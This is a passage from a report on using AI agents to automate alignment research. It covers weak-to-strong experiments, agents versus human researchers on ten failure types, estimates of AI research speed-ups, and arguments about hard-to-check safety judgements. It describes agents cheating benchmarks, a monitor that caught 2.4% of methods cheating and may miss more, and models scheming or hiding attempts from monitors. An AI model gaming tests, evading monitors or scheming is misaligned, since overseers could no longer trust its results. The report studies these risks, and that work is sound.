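It is also unclear whether the directions need to come from an expert. The benefit may have come from having the agents try different approaches, which a program could arrange by assigning broad types of method at random. In early trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse. Many of the ideas were again versions of self-training, and others sounded sensible but failed in practice. This does not show that people write better directions, because Claude's ideas were also much more specific than the directions in the main experiment.

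When the researchers required a fixed sequence of steps, from proposal to plan to code, the agents did worse than when they organised their own work. Left alone, they ran small experiments to test an assumption before committing to a full training run. The human guidance that helped in this study was a push towards variety at the start.

### When evaluation becomes the scarce work

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is "moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals". An eval, or evaluation, is a test that scores how well a method works. With a reliable score, agents can try hundreds of ideas at modest cost. Anthropic adds that this volume might make up for a lack of research taste, since agents could find by trial and error what an experienced researcher would guess. This can work only where each trial is cheap and the score can be trusted.

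The authors put substantial effort into making the tests hard to cheat, and agents still found ways around the problem on two of the three datasets, which supports the authors' conclusion. The $18,000 does not include the cost of that effort. At the exchange rate used earlier, an average grant from the Alignment Project would pay for more than 30 runs of this size, but a funder would first need people to prepare 30 problems worth running.

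Suppose two researchers need two months to build and check a good test, and a team of agents needs five days to work on it. The researchers can prepare six tests a year, enough to keep the agents busy for 30 days. A second team of agents would add nothing, while two more researchers would double the number of problems the agents can work on. In this case people and agents are complements, and someone who can design sound tests is worth much more than someone who can only adjust existing methods. That advantage would shrink if agents also learned to design the tests, which was not part of this experiment.

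People also have to check the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's early premise that judging an idea is easier than coming up with one, at least for a problem where solutions can be judged largely by their score. Wen and colleagues expect the premise to become less true if developers train agents only to raise scores, because the agents' methods may then become too strange for people to follow.

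In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place the experiment in an early stage of automation, in which people still set the targets and judge whether a result holds outside the test. They argue that human judgement on such matters is often systematically wrong. If so, designing evaluations takes more than engineering, because someone must also decide whether a high score means that a model is aligned.

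PGR itself is an example of the difficulty, because calculating it requires correct labels, both to measure accuracy and to find out how well the student could do. Wen and colleagues had those labels because they chose questions with known answers. People who supervise a system on questions they cannot answer will have no such labels, so they will have no PGR to improve. Anthropic hopes that a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects could be used to train agents to judge research that has no clear score. That would ease the shortage of human evaluators, but the method would have to transfer to new tasks, which the agents' methods have so far done only in part.

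## An experiment on ten known failures: AI agents and 28 human researchers

Wen and colleagues compared their agents with only two people, on a single problem. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues published a broader comparison, with ten kinds of misbehaviour and 28 paid researchers. Each task was to train a model to stop one kind of misbehaviour, which alignment teams at AI companies do routinely. A few months earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an agent that does this with little human help for failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

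### The ten failures and the agents' routine

The ten failures are ones that researchers have studied widely and that a released model might plausibly show:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
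| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, contradicts what it says when asked neutrally |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
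| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a small open model, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, with plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the published methods and wrote instructions for reproducing them. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeated these steps:

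1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and search the web for more.
2. Choose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to a monitoring agent, which rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, then share the score and the code.

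The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. They produced about 150 scored methods per failure.

### How the scoring works

Each benchmark gives a model a score between 0 and 1. The share of the safety gap that a method closes on that benchmark is

C = (after − before) / (1 − before)

where "before" is the untrained model's score and "after" is the score of the same model once the method has trained it. Each failure has three to five benchmarks. The overall score is the geometric mean of their C values, which means multiplying the values together and taking the root that matches their number.

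Suppose a model starts at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 on three benchmarks, and training raises it to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. It has closed 80%, 25% and 50% of the gaps to a perfect score of 1. The overall result is the geometric mean of these percentages, 46%, a little below their ordinary average of 52%. If the second score had stayed at 0.6, the overall result would have been zero however much the other two had improved, so a method has to help on every benchmark to score above zero.

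A method also scores zero if it clearly harms the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow precise instructions. This check is fairly loose, because it catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be noise, but drops in all ten are hard to attribute to chance. The August version of the study claimed that the methods preserved general capability, and the later version says they "largely" did.

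### Whether the models became safer

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues had hidden one more benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top method did better than the untrained model on all ten. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

They then ran behavioural audits with a tool called Petri. One AI model invents new scenarios to provoke the misbehaviour over several turns of conversation, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher scores for worse behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. This is the best evidence that the training changed their behaviour, because nobody had used the audits to choose the methods.

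But a higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports audits of four methods from across the ranking for each of two failures. On deception, the untrained model's audit score was 7.5. A mid-ranked method lowered it to 5.4, while the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model's score was 8.7, and a mid-ranked method lowered it to 2.5 and the winner to 2.1.

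So almost all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. The benchmarks may not capture what would make the models safer still, or models this small may not be able to get much safer. Eight methods are too few to tell. But if the pattern is general, the agents' lead over the human researchers may also mean less than it seems, because it is measured in benchmark scores.

### The human researchers

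The 28 researchers had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They chose the failure they felt most confident about and had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in detail. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea, but the idea itself had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each submission. The researchers produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

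The researchers never got to see a result and try again. An agent could find out why its method failed and fix it on the next attempt, whereas a researcher whose method failed on one benchmark scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it. The average was 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea had a valid score above zero.

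The agents would probably have won even if their ideas had been no better than the researchers'. For each failure there were about 150 methods from agents and about four from people. If the methods were equally good on average, and nobody learned between attempts, the best one would come from an agent 97% of the time, and the agents would win all seven contests about four times in five. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) repeated this caution.

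Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger than it was. On deception, it compares the 85% of the gap that the agents closed with 20% for the human researchers, but the 20% is the average of six proposals. It also puts the agents' best method 20% ahead of the best human one. Depending on how one reads that figure, the best researcher closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, at least three times the human average, without running any experiments. The best researcher's result was closer to the agents' result than to the human average.

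The best human idea on deception relied on the same mechanism as the agents' winning method. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked neutrally. The agents added refinements, such as pairs of examples that differ only in that one contains a false statement and the other a true one. A researcher with a few days and a graphics processor might have found something similar.

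Stronger researchers might also have done better from the start. Chen and colleagues note that researchers at leading AI companies may have better incentives, more resources and more time. The participants knew their subject, but they had an average of 2.5 years' experience, so they were not the senior people employers find hardest to hire.

### What each side cost

The computing needed to run the Claude model cost about $4 an hour per agent, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. An idea that took a researcher eight hours therefore cost $1,200, and the roughly four ideas per failure cost about $4,800. If the 6.4 hours that five agents took to overtake the best of those ideas are clock time, the agents worked 32 hours in total, which cost about $128.

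The $128 excludes the graphics processors the agents used to train models. In the weak-to-strong study, an agent-hour cost $22 with this computing included. At that rate the 32 hours would cost about $700, or about 15% of the $4,800. So the agents' advantage in cost is much clearer than their advantage in the quality of individual ideas. Neither side's cost includes preparing the benchmarks, which both needed.

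The saving is in labour, which matters less when experiments are expensive. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* also describes two week-long runs on larger models, of 32 and 72 billion parameters, each with 12 agents and eight graphics processors per agent. One such run would cost about $8,000 for inference, at $4 an hour per agent, and about $32,000 for processors, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per processor. If a human researcher could avoid a third of the unpromising experiments in such a run, the saving on processors alone would pay for about 70 hours of their time.

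More agent time did not always help either. In the run on the larger model, the agents found the winning method 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 methods that followed beat it. The marginal return to their labour had fallen to zero, at least for the score they were trying to raise.

### Whether human ideas helped the agents

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing what a person adds to a team that already has agents, which a contest between people and agents does not show. They started 30 new runs, each with one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents with a human idea first had to implement it faithfully, but could then change it, combine it with others, or abandon it if something else clearly worked better.

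The two groups did about equally well. In this setting, the marginal return to one more researcher's idea was close to zero.

Giving each agent a different idea did not help either. In a separate test on jailbreaks, seven teams of five agents started without a human idea, seven with one shared idea, and seven with a different idea for each agent. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference could have been due to chance. Having different ideas made the teams' early methods more varied, but this advantage disappeared after about 20 attempts. By the second half of the runs, all three groups were mostly using a single type of method.

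These tests compare one more idea with none, and all the agents had access to decades of published research by people. The value of that research as a whole may be large. In a small test on sycophancy, a team without internet access closed 29.4% of the gap with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. This is weak evidence, because each condition was run only once and results varied by more than this between identical runs. But it fits the familiar pattern in which the average return is high and the marginal return is low. As The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* points out, people will also have to keep adding to the literature that the agents use.

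The human ideas may have added little because they resembled what the agents would have tried anyway. Claude models rated the human idea's novelty at 36 out of 100 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods. When Chen and colleagues made the agents discard every proposal that a judge considered unoriginal, the winning methods' ratings rose to 64 and 66. In audits, the more original method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Claude may not judge its own originality impartially, but this simple rule seems to have produced more unusual methods than the researchers did.

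The researchers contributed only at the start. Nobody tested what would happen if a person read the first 50 results and told the agents what to try next. Chen and colleagues reasonably suggest that people could refine the methods that agents find, but their experiment provides no evidence for this.

### Why directions helped in the earlier study

Assigned directions did seem to help in the weak-to-strong study, but that result came from only one team of each kind. The later study had 30 runs of each kind, so its finding that guidance made no difference is better supported for the problems it covers.

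The 28 researchers also gave more detailed guidance than Wen and colleagues, who kept their directions vague because detailed ideas had worked badly in early trials. This may explain why the researchers' ideas did not help, although they did no harm either.

Variety also lasted longer in the earlier study, where agents with assigned directions kept exploring different types of method. In the jailbreak test, agents were free to leave their starting directions and did so after a few hours, so those directions cannot have had much effect on the rest of the search.

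The most important difference may be how much of the problem earlier research had already solved. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposed methods used one published technique, and on power seeking, 95% belonged to one family. The agents still made steady progress, presumably because the literature already contained something that worked. In weak-to-strong supervision, the published methods did poorly, and agents that all took the obvious approach missed better ones.

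If this is right, human guidance helps more on problems where the existing literature is a poor guide, and a new researcher who proposes another way to reduce sycophancy adds less than one who starts work on a less familiar problem. But the agents in the later study ran on a newer model and had a literature survey, either of which might have made guidance unnecessary. Repeating the weak-to-strong experiment with Opus 4.8 and several teams of each kind would show whether directions still help.

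### Choosing what to measure

People contributed more through the benchmarks than through their ideas for training. When one team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third. Three larger teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. Their methods did well on the benchmark they were using but, on average, made almost no difference on others.

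Adding a good benchmark can therefore determine whether the agents' work is useful at all, which adding another training idea did not do in these experiments. Chen and colleagues checked each candidate benchmark by hand, reading about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to see whether the answer key was correct and whether the test provoked the intended failure.

They also had to anticipate how a method could raise the score without improving the model. In the two runs on larger models, they rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, this check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring method reached 48 out of 100 but failed the check, and the best acceptable method reached only 22. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with a much better safety score.

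A mistake in the score can now misdirect hundreds of experiments. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would automate part of this work by turning a few examples of a new failure into a test, but they have not built it.

### A trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

In the main experiment, a powerful model improved much weaker ones. Developers who automate alignment research will also need weaker models to improve stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had gone through some initial alignment training but not most of it. The early version scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Sonnet 5 scored 156, so Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker.

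The agent could create training data but could not invent new training methods. It had to reduce all ten failures together and was scored by Petri audits. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, the best of which closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is a much better result than the earlier trial on Sonnet 4, where the gain was small enough to be noise. It suggests that agents may soon be able to help prepare alignment data for commercial models. But the agent chose its solution because it scored well on these audits, while Anthropic's full training has to cover much more than ten failures. A fairer comparison would score both models on an audit the agent had not used. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial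 model might go through afterwards.

Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, apparently because it used only about 2,400 training examples. The comparison is misleading if most of the production examples serve purposes that the audit does not measure. Chen and colleagues make a weaker claim, comparing the 2,400 examples with published training procedures for open models, which used between 300,000 and 1.4 million human or automated comparisons of answers.

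### Cheating, and problems with slower feedback

A monitoring agent found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods from the main experiment, or 2.4%. One of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none was the method that Chen and colleagues reported. The true number may be higher, since the monitor was another Claude model. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not. Checking all 1,601 methods by hand, at an hour each, would take one person 40 full working weeks.

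The published response to the study has so far been mainly press reports. No independent replication seems to have appeared, although the code is public.

All ten failures had benchmarks that could return a score within about half an hour. Some other failures have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve, and others may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If every trial took 24 hours, five agents could complete ten trials in 48 hours instead of about 150. A good first guess would then matter much more. The researcher who did best on deception closed most of the gap with a good first guess.

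## How much AI systems speed up research in everyday use

In ordinary research, people choose their own tasks, change them halfway through, and often have no score for judging the results. Nobody works through the same week twice, once with AI and once without, so most estimates of the speed-up rest on a guess about what would have happened without AI. Some estimates measure how long agents run. Others measure how much code people produce, how much time AI saves on a given task, how much more valuable someone's work becomes, or how much faster a whole organisation makes progress. The gains on these last four measures tend to get smaller in the order listed.

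### What the laboratories report

When OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have built an automated research intern, it also published figures on how its research staff use coding agents. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. These figures measure how much work people hand over, so an agent that spends all night on a mistaken approach adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

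OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to intervene at least once. This is consistent with an intern that works under human direction, but someone has to monitor the work closely. The figure counts a one-line correction the same as an hour spent fixing the agent's work, so it gives little indication of how much time the agent saved the researcher. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

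Agents have fairly clearly replaced colleagues as a source of help when experiments break down. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for this, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. A small alignment group that never had such a team to turn to may gain even more from agents' help than OpenAI does. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. That is one person's preference, but it fits the prediction of Teichman's interviewees that they will need fewer junior staff to carry out technical work.

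Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, as rated by the company's own models. Even if the 26% is accurate, it would imply a modest speed-up. If people would otherwise have done that work themselves, handing it to Claude would let them do about 35% more of the rest.

The company makes more modest claims about its overall pace. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic writes that the model is "not close to substituting for" the company's research scientists and engineers and does not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In the later card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also reports no sustained doubling of the pace.

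### From merged code to research progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but was giving his own view, calculated what this implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total output. In his simplest model, the uplift is

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.8. Eight times as much code therefore produces less than three times as much research, because the model assumes that AI does nothing for the reading, thinking and discussion that fill the other half of the time.

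Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work, and his estimate stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range. In his most extreme case, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code, however fast AI wrote it. An eightfold increase would be impossible on that assumption, so people must be producing a good deal of code that they would once have done without, or AI must be using more lines to do the same job.

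Both are likely. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with AI as without it. Kwa's rough correction for this, in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, lowers the uplift to about 1.8 to 2.1. He also gives examples of barely useful code from METR staff, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. His central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

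Experiments need chips as well as researchers, so a laboratory whose researchers all become 2.5 times as productive speeds up by less than that. Kwa cites a proposal by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research may vary with researcher uplift to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.5 raises the pace by a factor of about 1.7, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.5. On these numbers, Anthropic could be right that AI has not doubled the pace of its research, even though its researchers get far more done.

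The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 would make the company's research 2.1 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. The following month, however, Anthropic described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling. This mismatch is one of several reasons to think that people overestimate how much AI helps them, though it does not prove the staff wrong, because the formula's exponents are rough guesses.

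### Trials, and why they have become harder to run

Randomised trials avoid relying on people's impressions. In early 2025, METR (2026) paid experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between the developers' impressions and the measured times is still a reason to treat every survey with caution.

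METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% for the newcomers, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, partly because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others left an agent running while they did something else and could not say how long the task had taken.

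The missing tasks are probably the ones AI helps with most, so the trial is likely to understate the gain. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some of the busiest people. This kind of experiment now works worst for the heaviest users of AI, who would be the most useful to study.

Surveys can reach such people, but they again rely on impressions. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers and academics. It asked them separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful AI made their work to their team. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the question was worded.

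METR gives an example in which the calculated speed-up is much larger than the benefit to research. An academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that hardly matters to the research. Building it by hand would have taken 30 times as long, so the academic would never have done it. If the other nine-tenths of the week are unchanged, the calculated speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes the same point about estimates based on the code that AI writes. Without AI, engineers would build less or build it differently, so the time needed to reproduce everything by hand is an upper limit on the time saved.

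Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of people replied to METR's emails, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both were overstating the increase in value.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of AI use across a whole organisation comes from a software company rather than a research laboratory. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests (sets of code changes accepted into a shared program). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

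The company reached its target in the tenth month. He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase was due to AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools and continued to rise as they used them more. The preferred estimate for April 2026 is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, well below the raw doubling, because some of the rise happened across the whole company at once.

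Even this smaller figure is uncertain. Developers chose when to adopt AI. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted it gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly above zero. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also checked whether developers had gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, and found that the median pull request had become larger.

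The strain appeared in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it is merged. The company was also growing, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
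| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. To keep each reviewer's workload at its earlier level, the company would have needed about twice as many reviewers. As in the earlier example of agents that produce more results than people can verify, one more careful reviewer would have helped more than one more developer who only wrote code.

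It is unclear how much harm the thinner review did. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are rough measures of quality, and they suit commercial software better than alignment research, because customers will often complain about a broken feature, while an evaluation that wrongly passes a deceptive model may draw no complaints.

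Something similar seems to be happening in AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor, rather than each pull request, counts equally, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. Among contributors with the heaviest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

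Developers at He's company gained much more in newer code (44%) than in code from before 2022 (12%, which could be due to chance). Alignment researchers often write fresh code for each experiment, so their gains may be closer to the higher figure. The gains did not differ significantly between junior and senior engineers. Teichman's interviewees thought senior engineers got more out of agents, but they were talking about code quality, which a count of pull requests does not measure.

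The gains shrink again between writing code and releasing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A release is closer to something people can use than code is, much as a reliable finding is closer to research progress than the code behind it.

### Where agents lose their way on open questions

Besides reviewing code, people also have to spend time noticing when a line of research is failing and thinking of a better one. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished papers, and the agents did this badly. The papers' original authors reviewed the results as conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

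One question, which is close to alignment, concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, a subject that researchers at the AI Security Institute had studied. The other was how to detect when the data that a certain kind of model receives no longer resemble the data it was built for. Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but gave them up after small tests on artificial or hand-picked examples. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and, with more than 100 hours left, started writing a paper about why such a detector would not work.

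Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. A reviewing agent that used the conference's form never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, whereas a good researcher might have started again. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool. David Africa, an author of the personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

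Budget did not hold the agents back, since each had $3,000 to spend on running the Claude model and used less than half of it. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, leaving little for testing the one it chose. Its result had many of the same weaknesses.

The reviewers thought a finding by the personas agent was potentially interesting. Earlier research had found that a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers may start to misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. The engineering also went better than expected. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. However, Kirgis and colleagues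 had to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. They released reviews and records so that others can check. A more important limit for judging everyday research is that nobody steered the agents. A researcher who checked on them after the first day might have sent them back to a better dataset. If a few minutes of such advice can rescue several days of an agent's work, people with good judgement are now worth much more, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test this.

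### What is known about safety researchers

No published study appears to have measured how much AI speeds up alignment researchers as a group. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic cover research staff in general, and OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. There are only a few small pieces of direct evidence on safety work.

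The closest thing to a measurement comes from METR, whose staff test models for dangerous abilities. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. The method has three steps:

1. Count the ten-minute periods in which the person typed something to the agent, which gives the time they spent.
2. Have a language model read a summary of each session and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI.
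3. Divide the second figure by the first.

Individual results ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest result ran more than two main agents at once on average, while most of the others ran little more than one.

METR treats these numbers as soft upper limits. The language model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and in one sample, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that the staff member would not otherwise have done. If such work were worth nothing, a measured fourfold speedup would fall to about twofold. The figures also leave out everything people do without the agent. In METR's example, a researcher who codes with the agent for four hours at a fourfold speedup and spends another four hours in meetings has an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

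METR's staff also took part in its survey and reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects that they were more careful because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial. It says they may also have worried too much about that result, or that AI may help less with their kind of work. The survey cannot rule out this last explanation, which would matter most for alignment.

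In the post *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher estimates that six to 12 months of progress in tools might make their current work 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it was a year earlier. They had expected a larger speedup while experimenting on toy models, where they could try many small variants in runs of less than an hour and score them on fairly concrete measures. When the project moved to real models, the measures became less clear and more of the work consisted of thinking about which variant was worth running. Runs also took more than three hours, and agents can write the code for a run faster but can't shorten the run itself.

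Speedups in general AI research are a reasonable guide to speedups in the parts of alignment research that involve the same activities. A person who trains models to be less sycophantic uses much the same tools as someone who trains them to be better at mathematics, and should see similar gains. For other work, the gain depends heavily on the share of time spent coding. In Kwa's formula, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of 2.8 to someone who used to spend half their time coding, 1.9 at 30%, and 1.2 at 10%. A theorist who works on eliciting latent knowledge may be near the bottom of that range, unless AI also helps with the thinking. If it does, as Anthropic's staff seem to believe, the formula understates the gain for everyone, and most of all for the theorist.

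These differences affect which researchers to hire as well as how many. If AI doubles an experimental researcher's output but raises a theorist's by only a fifth, a new experimental researcher becomes more valuable relative to a new theorist, as long as there are people to interpret the results and chips to run the experiments.

New researchers also need a budget for agents. Matching the agent use of OpenAI's median researcher, at $600 a day for 250 working days, would cost $150,000 a year at list prices. For all 604 people on McAleese's list, that would be about $90 million, or about 5% of what the largest funders expected to give in 2026. Most researchers may need less. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied used an average of $856 of Claude Code a month in April 2026, less than a tenth of the OpenAI figure. Their monthly spending had risen about twentyfold since the previous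 July, while their output had risen 1.7-fold.

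## Research whose results people cannot easily check

In both controlled comparisons, agents could find out within hours whether an idea had worked. Much alignment research has no such quick test, and many people expect human labour to stay valuable there longest. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue in detail that automating this research could go badly wrong.

In 2024, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to check. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like one.

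Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement on them is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

### How automated research could mislead people

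Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan close to Leike's original one. In this plan, each generation of AI agents helps people study the next, and together they produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimated probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor.

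Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents do not sabotage the research. They argue that the plan could fail even so:

1. The company needs an assessment that is accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise judgements, so it will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents make the judgements.
3. Errors in AI-produced research are likely to be harder to spot than errors in human research.
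4. Other fields find such errors by trying things out, but in alignment a failed trial could be a catastrophe.

They conclude that agents must learn to make these judgements reliably before anyone depends on them, and that nobody yet knows how to train agents to do this.

Safety assessments almost certainly require judgements that are hard to check. Researchers cannot put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then decide what the results imply about the real system. They must also decide how far separate findings support each other and which lines of research deserve more resources. Capabilities researchers face fewer such decisions because they can usually measure what they want to improve.

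Even tasks that seem well defined involve judgement. An agent that tests a model for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to set up, how to interpret the responses and which responses to report.

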